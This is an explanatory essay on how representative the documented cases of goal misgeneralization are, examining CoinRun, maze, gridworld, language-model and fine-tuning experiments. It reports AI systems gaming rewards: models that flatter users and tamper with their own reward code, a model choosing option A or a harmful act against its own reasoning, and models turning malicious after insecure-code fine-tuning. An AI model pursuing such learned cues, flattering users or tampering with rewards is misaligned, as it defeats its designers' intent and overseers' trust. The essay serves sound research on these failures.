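# How Representative Are the Documented Cases of Goal Misgeneralization?

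## What goal misgeneralization is, and what a case can be representative of

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Researchers gave it this name in 2022, but the concern is older. In a well-known example, an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin always was during training, and kept running there after researchers moved the coin. Like this one, most of the famous examples were set up deliberately. That makes the failure easy to see, but it also makes it hard to tell from these examples what to expect of systems built for ordinary use.

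### Training, reward and new situations

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behavior rule by rule. They start with a mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run an algorithm that changes those numbers bit by bit until the function's outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the method as positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. Developers of language models use it to make outputs match human preferences and to improve performance in mathematics and programming, where answers have to be correct.

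A score can guide a system only in the situations where it is computed. Two settings of the parameters may score the same throughout training and then behave quite differently in other situations. Which one the algorithm finds depends partly on chance (such as the random numbers it starts from) and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a given model and algorithm to favor some solutions over others. This hardly matters while new situations resemble the old ones, but it starts to matter under a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later.

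### Three conditions

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set three conditions for their examples, on top of the requirement that the feedback in training was correct:

- The system behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, with no further training in between.
- It visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
- Observers can attribute a goal to it there, meaning some non-trivial task at which it does nearly as well as possible.

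"Goal" has a weaker meaning here than in everyday speech. It describes behavior, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that the system need not represent the goal internally or desire anything.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which reported the original CoinRun experiment, uses a different definition. It requires low reward in the new setting together with behavior that looks goal-directed. Under its formal test, behavior counts as goal-directed when the path a system takes is, on average, more probable if the system is an agent pursuing some reward than if it is a device following an unoptimized rule. Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. A game-playing system that could no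 longer recognize a coin away from its usual wall might therefore meet the Langosco definition but not Shah's.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest definition. A system must be optimal for the intended reward in all its training situations, but in new situations it must be optimal for some other goal and very poor at the intended one. Few real networks are exactly optimal at anything, so this definition is more useful for proofs than for counting cases.

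### A worked example: booking flights

Shah and colleagues give a toy case small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by searching for three weights, on cost, number of stops and flying at night, that reproduce her past choices. It scores each flight by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, then books the flight with the highest score.

Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes paying, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes night flights. The assistant happens to learn (1, −5, 2), which has the same weight on stops but favors high prices and night flights. The first six rows below are the flights in the two training choices. The last two are an added illustration, with invented prices.

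| Choice | Flight | Cost | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Non-stop, night | 7 | **−10** | **9** |
| | One stop, night | 4 | −12 | 1 |
| | One stop, day | 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 | Non-stop, night | 8 | **−11** | **10** |
| | One stop, night | 5 | −13 | 2 |
| | One stop, day | 7 | −12 | 2 |
| New | Non-stop, day | 3 | **−3** | 3 |
| | Non-stop, night | 9 | −12 | **11** |

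The assistant picks the same flight under both sets of weights in each training choice, so it scores 100 percent with either set. The four comparisons between chosen and rejected flights reduce to three requirements: the weight on stops must be at most three times the cost weight, at most the night weight minus the cost weight, and at most the night weight plus the cost weight. A sufficiently negative weight on stops satisfies all three, whatever weights the assistant has learned for cost and night.

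The assistant then has to choose between two non-stop flights, so the feature that settled every earlier choice no longer distinguishes the options. Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight, which she would consider worse.

The feedback was correct, since the records showed what Alice really chose. But both flights she took were night flights, and each cost more than at least one that she turned down. These features are cues (many papers call them proxies), meaning features that go along with the intended goal in training and that a system may end up following. The choice between the two non-stop flights is a separating situation, one in which following the cue and following the intended goal lead to different behavior.

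The example also meets the three conditions. The assistant performed perfectly in training and badly afterwards. It still reads prices, stops and hours correctly, and resetting three numbers would make it serve Alice well. Its bookings fit a goal, though not the only one possible, since weights of (0.999, −5, 2) would explain them equally well.

### Two neighboring failures

A system that breaks down in a new situation suffers a capability failure. Shah and colleagues show the contrast with goal misgeneralization in a single agent, which had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and had learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it past every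 obstacle and was penalized repeatedly, even though it could observe its own past reward. Getting stuck or acting at random would usually have earned it a reward of 0 or 1. The agent's competence made the result worse, and this possibility is the main reason safety researchers treat goal misgeneralization separately from ordinary breakdowns.

Specification gaming is the other related failure. The training signal is wrong and rewards the unwanted behavior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model, the program that scores its answers, associates length with quality. This failure doesn't require a new situation. An assistant scored on the airline's commission would have booked Alice expensive flights from the first day of training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google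 DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describes the specification as flawed in specification gaming and underspecified in goal misgeneralization.

The line is easy to draw for Alice's assistant but harder to draw in other cases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a developer can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize badly as well. The DeepMind paper describes a case of both, in which language models that had learned minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their own reward. When the feedback came from human raters, we can't tell which failure occurred without knowing what those raters would have preferred.

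### That it can happen, how often, and in what form

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces a range of meanings of "representative", including "typical", a proportionate match between sample and population, and mere coverage. It concludes that the word "can rarely stand alone". A documented case of goal misgeneralization might support any of three claims, which need very different evidence.

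The weakest claim a case can support is that the failure can happen. One sound case is enough for this, even if somebody arranged it, just as a bridge that collapses in a laboratory shows that bridges of that design can collapse. Friedl and colleagues support the same claim with a proof. They show that if training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a sharply different one, a method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal, even when all feedback was perfect. Their theorem doesn't give the probability of this happening.

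A claim about how often the failure happens needs a denominator, and there are at least three candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains Alice's assistant ten times and nine versions come out favoring expensive night flights. Forty cues were correlated with Alice's choices in the records, and the assistants come to rely on two of them. One booking in a thousand offers the kind of choice that exposes the problem. The failure rate is then 90 percent of training runs, 5 percent of cues, or, averaged over the ten versions, 0.09 percent of bookings. "How often" has no answer until someone names the population (training runs, cues or situations in use), and a person who quotes one of these numbers as *the* rate is misleading people, even if unintentionally.

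The last of those populations is the hardest to know in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) models a distribution shift as a change in how common separating situations are, from a small share α in training to a larger share β afterwards. It focuses mainly on α close to 0 and β close to 1. Researchers can set β as high as they like in an experiment, but in a product it depends on the users and the world, and it may be tiny.

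Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study a named population, so it is clear what their percentages are percentages of. They trained 108 agents to seek colored shapes in small mazes, some on a single goal and some on two goals in sequence. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pairing. The population is limited to eight-by-eight mazes and does not extend to chatbots.

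"Representative" can also mean something like "typical", so that a case shows the form the failure usually takes. Even within toy mazes, the evidence about what is typical conflicts. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following color over shape. Brown and Young tested far more agents and objects and found that shape tended to drive behavior more strongly than color. Something in the objects or the networks presumably accounts for the difference, but anyone who had generalized from the yellow gem alone would have wrongly concluded that agents typically follow color over shape.

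Biologists have a related difficulty with the fruit fly, which Chasalow and Levy discuss as the "model organism" problem. A field that relies on a few convenient subjects may learn a great deal about them and miss whatever they leave out. At least as of April 2025, the convenient cases of goal misgeneralization left out the form that most worries safety researchers, in which a system develops long-horizon goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reported some examples of goal misgeneralization but none of this kind.

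### Who made the correlation, and who made the case

How much we can infer from a case about the frequency or form of goal misgeneralization depends heavily on where its misleading correlation came from. Some correlations are planted, meaning that researchers put them into training to produce the failure. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues recount, researchers trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies and deliberately used only wolf pictures with snow in them, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

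One system for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and one for chest X-rays was more likely to predict pneumonia for images from hospitals with sicker patients. Both correlations were already present in data collected for another purpose, so these cases show that misleading cues turn up in ordinary work without anyone planting them. They are weaker evidence about goals, because classifying images involves little goal pursuit, and Langosco and colleagues warn that capability failures and goal failures are difficult to tell apart in such systems.

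A case as a whole can also be classed as constructed or found. In a constructed case, researchers designed the task or the training to show goal misgeneralization. In a found case, somebody noticed the failure in a system trained for another purpose. Shah and colleagues call these "hand-designed" and "in the wild". They put three of their five main examples in the first category and two in the second, one of those two only as a possible example. The sphere-visiting agent is the clearer found case, because a DeepMind team had trained it to study how agents learn from one another. However, researchers introduced the anti-expert at test time, so "found" describes how the training came about, not whether the separating situation would ever arise in use.

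The two distinctions overlap only partly. Every case with a planted correlation is constructed, but a constructed case can also use an inherited correlation. In CoinRun, for example, the correlation is inherited because the game puts the coin at the end of the level by default.

Shah and colleagues write that many of their examples were designed to display the failure and so "do not provide much information" on how likely it is in practice. Found cases are better evidence that the failure arises unprompted, but they do not yield a rate either. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) lists the absence of selective forces as one meaning of a representative sample, which is that nothing in the way the sample came about favored some observations over others. Collections of failures rarely have that property. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022),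 Shah, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind invited researchers to submit examples of goal misgeneralization to a public spreadsheet. Researchers whose systems ignored a misleading cue and behaved as intended had nothing to submit. Adding more examples to the spreadsheet does not remove this selection effect, a distortion that arises because people are more likely to look for, notice or publish some cases than others.

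## How the standard demonstrations were built

The standard cases of goal misgeneralization come from two 2022 papers. Langosco and colleagues reported four, and Shah and colleagues presented five as their main examples. Researchers constructed seven of these nine. How much we can learn from them about other systems depends on who arranged the training correlation between the intended goal and the learned one, whether that correlation ever failed during training, and who arranged the situation that exposed the problem.

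Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization, which also serve as instructions for building a demonstration. First, training must be varied enough for the system to learn a real skill, because an agent that sees too little variety tends to memorize a sequence of moves that fails anywhere else. Second, the environment must contain a cue that accompanies the intended goal in training but not reliably afterwards. They consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost every real problem calls for varied training and complicated environments contain many cues. Even when both are met, the system may still learn the intended goal.

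Someone who wants to produce the failure can therefore take a varied task and change the training, the test or both.

### Four video games

Langosco and colleagues adapted all four of their games from Procgen, a collection of simple arcade-style games in which a program generates each level. Their agents saw only the screen pixels and typically trained on 100,000 different levels.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, which predates Procgen, to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. CoinRun's designers wanted a game that existing algorithms could learn to play almost perfectly. The character starts on the far left, and the coin, which is the only source of reward, lies on the far right. Langosco and colleagues kept this arrangement for training but put the coin in random accessible places for the test.

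So the inherited correlation in the most famous case was also perfect. Short summaries tend to omit its origin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accurately describes an agent that learned to collect "a coin that was always in the same location during training", but a reader could easily suppose that the researchers had placed the coin there themselves.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the original Procgen maze game, in which a mouse has to find a single piece of cheese placed anywhere in a maze of 3×3 to 25×25 squares. For their first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze, then tested the agent with the cheese back in random places. The agent went to the corner. The unmodified game was in effect the test here, whereas in the CoinRun experiment it was used for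 training. The idea for the maze came from a 2020 forum post in which the safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed ways to study such failures experimentally, so he had described the case before anyone trained the agent.

For the second maze, the researchers replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and placed it at random, so the agent could not rely on its location. The line's color and shape now always appeared together. The agent's 89 percent preference for a yellow gem over a red line, mentioned earlier, comes from 102 test trials, which excluded mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

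This case is odd in two ways. First, the researchers planted the correlation between color and shape only in the sense that they picked the goal object. Any game with a single goal object has such a correlation, including the original game with its cheese. Second, nothing in training made "line" a more correct reading of the goal than "yellow thing". Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the result goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designers wanted lines.

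The fourth game, Keys and Chests, also began as a 2019 forum post by Matthew Barnett. Langosco and colleagues built it from Heist, a Procgen game in which the player gathers colored keys to open the locks around a gem. In their version, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. If a training level had, say, three keys and six chests, every key would be worth fetching, but in a test level with six keys and three chests, three of the keys would be useless. In the test levels, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest.

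In Keys and Chests, the cue was imperfect even in training. A key earned nothing until the agent took it to a chest, so an agent that collected keys and avoided chests would have scored zero. Langosco and colleagues therefore present it as a different type of example from the other three. The failure was also usually mild, since collecting surplus keys mostly just wasted the agent's time. Occasionally, though, the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, a feature left over from Heist. The researchers had arranged for the agent to overvalue keys, but they presumably hadn't planned for this behavior.

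### Two gridworlds and an arithmetic dialogue

Shah and colleagues wanted examples that did not depend on moving or recoloring an object. In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14×14 board with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Collecting an apple scores +1 and colliding with a monster scores −1. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision carries no penalty and removes both the monster and the shield. A good player focuses on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

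The researchers trained their main agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. Monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is nearly always sensible. In the longer episodes, agents often destroyed every monster and had no more use for shields. The agents trained on short episodes kept collecting them anyway, so they got fewer apples. To exclude outliers, the researchers trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and ran the remaining eight for 100 episodes each.

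The qualification "nearly always" matters because, as Shah and colleagues point out, training did contain the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The agent ate some apples and was rewarded for them, but was never rewarded for picking up a shield. The failure was also partial, since these agents collected more shields and fewer apples than agents with 200-step training but still pursued apples. Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and a full preference for shields.

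Tree Gridworld has no separate test at all. The agent learns continuously on a board with room for ten trees and earns +1 for each tree it chops down. When *n* trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears is

r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

The chance is about 29 percent with nine trees left, about 9 percent with one left, and one in a million with none left. The best policy is to chop sparingly when trees are scarce and, above all, never to take the last one.

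A beginner doesn't need to know this. It chops so clumsily that the board stays nearly full, and any improvement in its chopping brings more reward. Once it chops well, it clears most of the boards it is working on and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to spare the trees. (When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the trees never came back.) The researchers wrote the regrowth rule that made the separating situation possible, but the agent created that situation by becoming competent.

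The last constructed case uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and involves no reward. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt with ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before giving the answer. Language models can pick up a task from examples like these without any change to their parameters, which is called few-shot learning. The researchers then posed new expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

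Gopher generated the right questions when an expression had one or three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it still generated a question before answering, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2. It did so even though the prompt began with an explanation that the computer handles expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and gives the value once all of them are known.

Each of the ten example dialogues had exactly two questions, so the rule "ask two questions" fitted them as well as "ask at least one". If Gopher had followed the stricter rule, it would have asked two questions even when there were one or three unknowns, but it did not. Fitting every example was evidently not enough to make the model follow a rule.

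### Counting the nine cases

The other two of the nine are found cases. One is the agent that followed its partner around the colored spheres, and the other is InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. The table's first four rows come from Langosco and colleagues, and the other five come from Shah and colleagues.

| Case | Cue | Origin of the correlation | Perfect in training? | What separated cue and goal |
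|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Right-hand end of the level | Inherited | Yes | Researchers moved the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Upper right corner | Planted | Yes | Researchers moved the cheese |
| Maze with yellow line | Color | Planted | Yes | Researchers offered a yellow gem and a red line |
| Keys and Chests | Keys | Planted | No | Researchers reversed the ratio of keys to chests |
| Monster Gridworld | Shields | Planted | No, but nearly | Researchers ran longer episodes, in which the agent destroyed the monsters |
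| Tree Gridworld | Fast chopping | Planted | No, it held only for a clumsy agent | The agent's own chopping |
| Arithmetic dialogues | Asking before answering | Planted | Yes | Researchers posed sums without unknowns |
| Partner-following agent | The partner's path | Inherited (found case) | Yes, while the partner was present | Researchers swapped in an anti-expert |
| InstructGPT (possible case) | Informative answers | Inherited (found case) | Unknown | A question about stealing |

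In three of the nine demonstrations, the two mazes and the arithmetic dialogues, researchers planted a correlation that held without exception. CoinRun also has a perfect correlation, but it came with the game. In three more, researchers designed the correlation but it was imperfect. The remaining two are found cases.

Two of these entries are debatable. Someone who thinks that color and shape coincide in any game with one goal object might not count the yellow line correlation as planted. Shah and colleagues write that the tree-chopping agent always had an incentive to chop better until its first peak of reward, so one could call that correlation perfect until it broke. The number of planted, perfect correlations ranges from two to four, depending on how we classify these two.

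It is fair to say that researchers planted the correlation in six of the nine standard cases of goal misgeneralization, but it was both planted and perfect in at most four. Four would be fewer than half of the nine, though a bare majority of the seven constructed cases. The common claim that most cases rest on a perfect correlation planted by researchers is therefore an exaggeration for this set, and it is wrong about CoinRun, the case most people have in mind.

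Researchers arranged the test more often than they planted the correlation. In seven of the nine demonstrations, they created the situation that separated the intended goal from what had correlated with it in training. Those seven include CoinRun and the partner-following agent, where nobody planted the correlation. The arranged tests are probably a bigger concern than the training for judging how artificial the evidence is, because they don't show how often such a situation would arise in use.

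### Planted correlations in language models

Since 2025, researchers have built similar demonstrations with newer language models. They usually use fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further to adapt it to a task, because they can choose which features occur together in the fine-tuning data.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built the demonstration most similar to CoinRun. They turned 1,266 math word problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and always made A the correct answer. The models were rewarded for choosing the correct option, so the reward was never wrong, but always choosing A earned just as much as doing the math. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled, then tested both versions on 135 new questions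 with shuffled options.

A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got about 67 percent right after the shuffled training. After the always-A training, it chose A 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent right, about the same as guessing. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept their accuracy high under the same reward.

Some evidence suggests that the affected models could still do the math. In many answers, the written reasoning reached the correct number, but the model picked A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, a second language model acting as judge put the share of such answers at 66 percent, while a simple check for the correct number in the reasoning found 19 percent. The training schedule may also have encouraged the shortcut. In the first of three stages, the models replied with only a letter, and in the second they gave their answer before their reasoning, so for much of their training they had no written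 reasoning to base the choice on.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, planted correlations in order to test a remedy, which is to ask for the unwanted behavior openly in the training prompts so that the model does not take it up as a habit. Two of their four experiments fit the pattern:

- They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, after filtering the data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. Then they reversed the pattern for the test. They also tagged each review with the topics it mentioned, to make the correlation easier to learn.
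- They trained a model on problems about greatest common divisors in which a user proposed a solution and was always right. The model learned to praise the user, agree and work through the problem. The researchers then measured how often it agreed with users who were wrong.

In both experiments the training answers were true, and the problem was caused by what the researchers had left out. The other two experiments trained models directly on bad behavior (code that merely passes the visible test, and toxic replies), so they are closer to specification gaming.

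Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied the ambiguity directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned models on conversations expressing preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste for particular cheeses. Before the fine-tuning, one model was trained on synthetic documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by attachment to America. After identical cheese training, the first model preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Which of the two misgeneralized depends on which value the training was meant to instill.

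Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, went further and deliberately built in the failure as well as the correlation. They first trained a small model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on questions with label A only, after which the model answered as Alice almost every time. On the same underlying questions, its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent with label A and fell from 40 percent to zero with label B.

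The reward in that last stage was correct, but the model refused on label B because the researchers had explicitly taught it to in the earlier stage. Under a definition that requires correct feedback throughout training, this case would not count as goal misgeneralization. It does show how training on one kind of task can select among behaviors a model already has, and so change what the model does on other tasks.

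The planted, perfect correlation describes these newer experiments better than it describes the nine standard cases. But the newer experiments can't be counted in the same way, because they were chosen for having planted correlations.

Fine-tuning can also create an unintended correlation. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers on unrelated topics. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), who reanalyze this experiment in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, attribute this to the instructions used to generate the examples. The instructions asked for hidden, subtle flaws, as though a malicious programmer were at work, so every example carried a trace of that character as well as the flawed code. The same kind of code did not have this effect when the examples had an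 educational framing.

The researchers who built the dataset put the correlation there, but the result surprised them, so the case falls somewhere between planted and inherited. It is also an awkward fit for goal misgeneralization, because the training itself taught the model to do something harmful. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues added a milder example, in which fine-tuning on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts moved a model's answers to the right on unrelated political topics. Giving financial advice is a harmless task, and a political lean in the data is a looser correlation than "always A".

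### Why researchers build cases on purpose

Constructed cases provide little evidence about how often goal misgeneralization occurs, but one reason to build them is that the builder knows the intended goal. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so running past it was clearly not what the designers rewarded. With InstructGPT, it remains unclear whether the designers rewarded the behavior in question.

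Knowing a candidate cue also helps distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from plain incompetence, since either can cause a low score at the intended task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write a second reward function for the cue, which they never train on, and use it to score the finished agent in situations where the cue and the intended goal diverge. If the agent does badly by the intended reward and well by the cue's reward, it has kept its skills and is using them for something else. The researchers also check that the agent still performs in situations where cue and goal agree.

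Researchers who build a demonstration can also test competing explanations of the agent's behavior. "Run right" and "run to the wall" both describe what the CoinRun agent does, since levels end in a wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, which suggests that it relied on different cues from the part that chooses actions. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and network, they made the coin invisible, and the agent's score hardly changed. The agent apparently collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

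Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of goal-directedness that can be computed in small artificial worlds. They computed it on a 20×20 grid, using paths they had scripted to imitate each type of behavior. A path that headed efficiently for the goal's old location was several million times more probable for an agent than for an unoptimized device. A path that wandered at random after the starting point changed was only about 7 percent likely to be an agent's. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and it also needs a list of possible goals, which is hard to write down for most real systems.

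Language models allow another clean test, in which the wording stays fixed and only the cue moves. Mishra and colleagues gave their most susceptible model a choice between a harmful act and honest work. After the always-A training, it chose the harmful act 84 percent of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but a preference for harm can't easily explain the difference. Barzdukas and colleagues asked identical questions under different labels, which helps rule out lost ability as an explanation, because a model that can answer a question under one label has not lost the ability to answer it under another.

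Builders can also vary the training history freely, which is why Brown and Young chose mazes. Their agents had learned to find one object at a time, and nothing in training taught them how to choose between two unfamiliar ones. Their choices were still largely consistent. When the researchers scored each object using three quarters of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object it would favor in the remaining pairs about 90 percent of the time. Agents trained on two goals in a row kept some preference for the first, and reversing the order could change their final preferences. Establishing this for a commercial model would be very difficult because it would require repeating the model's training many times with the stages in different orders.

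Barzdukas and colleagues argue that clean, constructed demonstrations are useful because they show that a failure can occur and let researchers test predictions and remedies. They concede that their models may not closely resemble natural failures, though they think the mechanism might carry over in a more abstract form. This defense seems reasonable as long as researchers use the demonstrations only for those two purposes.

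The yellow-line maze shows the value of letting others rebuild a case, since its builders may not fully understand it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the image for the agent had made line objects invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so the original choice between them was uneven. They corrected this in a simpler maze, where a training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

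Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. An agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to spot the yellow line mainly through the green channel would later choose a green line over the gem, while one that had relied on the red channel would choose the gem. Which channel it used could depend only on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. This explanation is incomplete, because the agents' choices between red and green lines accounted for only a little over half of the variation in their choices between the gem and a red line.

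The designers meant to test whether agents would follow color or shape, but most agents seem to have followed brightness in a single channel, which a person would not consider either color or shape.

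## How tight the correlation must be before a system follows the cue

In five of the nine standard cases, the cue was perfectly correlated with the intended goal throughout training. Correlations are rarely perfect in data that people collect for other purposes. An ordinary collection of wolf photographs, for example, would include at least a few wolves on grass. If a handful of such exceptions is enough to teach a system the intended goal, the standard cases are a poor guide to ordinary training. Several teams have therefore varied how often the correlation fails.

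### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly instead of at the right-hand end. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomizing it in more levels reduced the failure further. In their usual training set of 100,000 levels, 2 percent is about 2,000.

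Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position a little in every training level, rather than a lot in a few, by placing it at random within the last fifth of the level. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere, including in the first four fifths, where none had appeared during training.

The same approach worked much less well in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. The corner was now an imperfect cue because the cheese was often some distance from it. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

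The layout of the levels may explain the difference. The CoinRun character starts on the far left, so an agent that has learned to run right and grab any coin on the way will come across most coins wherever they are. A mouse that has learned to go to the upper right and then look around will find cheese near that corner but miss cheese at the other end of the maze. If this is correct, the CoinRun agents may have still relied partly on the cue and succeeded anyway, and Shah's result is weaker evidence that mild variety is enough than it first appears.

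Shah and colleagues also prevented the shield-collecting misgeneralization in Monster Gridworld by lengthening the training episodes from 25 steps to 100. The longer episodes included situations without monsters, in which shields were useless. Agents trained this way behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps. But these situations were probably common in the longer episodes, so the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough.

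### How the failure can survive exceptions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can include exceptions and still allow goal misgeneralization. They divide levels into two kinds. In a non-separating level, every perfect way of pursuing the cue also pursues the intended goal perfectly. In a separating level, at least one perfect way of pursuing the cue scores more than some amount C below the best possible score on the intended goal. All scores lie between 0 and 1.

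Separating levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Real training is finite, so the theorem's only assumption about training is that it produces a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average training score is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. By the theorem, if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the cue perfectly in deployment and loses more than β × C there.

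The proof constructs the policy. Suppose it follows the cue in every level, and does so in the costly way wherever the level is a separating one. In non-separating levels it loses nothing. In separating levels it loses more than C, but never more than 1, because scores only run from 0 to 1. Averaging over the two kinds of level gives

training loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε

deployment loss > (1 − β) × 0 + β × C = βC.

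Suppose that 1 percent of training levels are separating (α = 0.01) and that a policy is good enough if its shortfall in training is at most 0.02. The cue-following policy loses at most 0.01 in training, so it is good enough. If 90 percent of deployment levels are separating and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in deployment.

The condition α ≤ ε covers the worst case, in which a policy that follows the cue loses a full point in every separating level. If it loses only about half a point, the training loss is about 0.5 × α, and the policy stays within the tolerance until separating levels make up about 4 percent of training. The milder the failure, the more separating levels training can include before the policy exceeds the tolerance.

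The theorem shows that the failure is possible, not that it is likely. A policy that pursues the intended goal everywhere also falls within the tolerance and scores at least as well. Whether training finds that policy or the misgeneralizing one depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the theorem. The tolerance is also hard to measure in practice, because doing so would require knowing the best possible score.

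A system can be unsafe even when α is larger than ε, because a policy can treat some separating levels differently from others. For example, it could go to the cheese when the cheese is near the corner, and to the corner otherwise. If every exception in training has the cheese near the corner, this policy loses nothing in training, however many exceptions there are. This is presumably part of what happened in the maze with the growing region.

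### Where ordinary training failed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games to find out what training does in practice. One is a simplified version of Langosco's cheese maze, with the cheese usually in the top left corner. Another is a simplified version of Keys and Chests. In the third, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the separating levels put the two in different places. They varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, and also trained some agents on no separating levels and others on only separating levels. They then tested every agent on separating levels.

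Ordinary training here means drawing levels at random from a fixed mixture and rewarding the intended goal. It failed when separating levels were rare and worked when their share of the mixture was above a threshold, which differed between games. The table includes Langosco's CoinRun result for comparison.

| Game | Cue | Share of separating levels at which ordinary training avoided the failure |
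|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Top left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | The dish | About 1% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Right-hand end of the level | 2%, the smallest non-zero share tested |

Below the thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored well on the cue in separating levels, so they were still capable.

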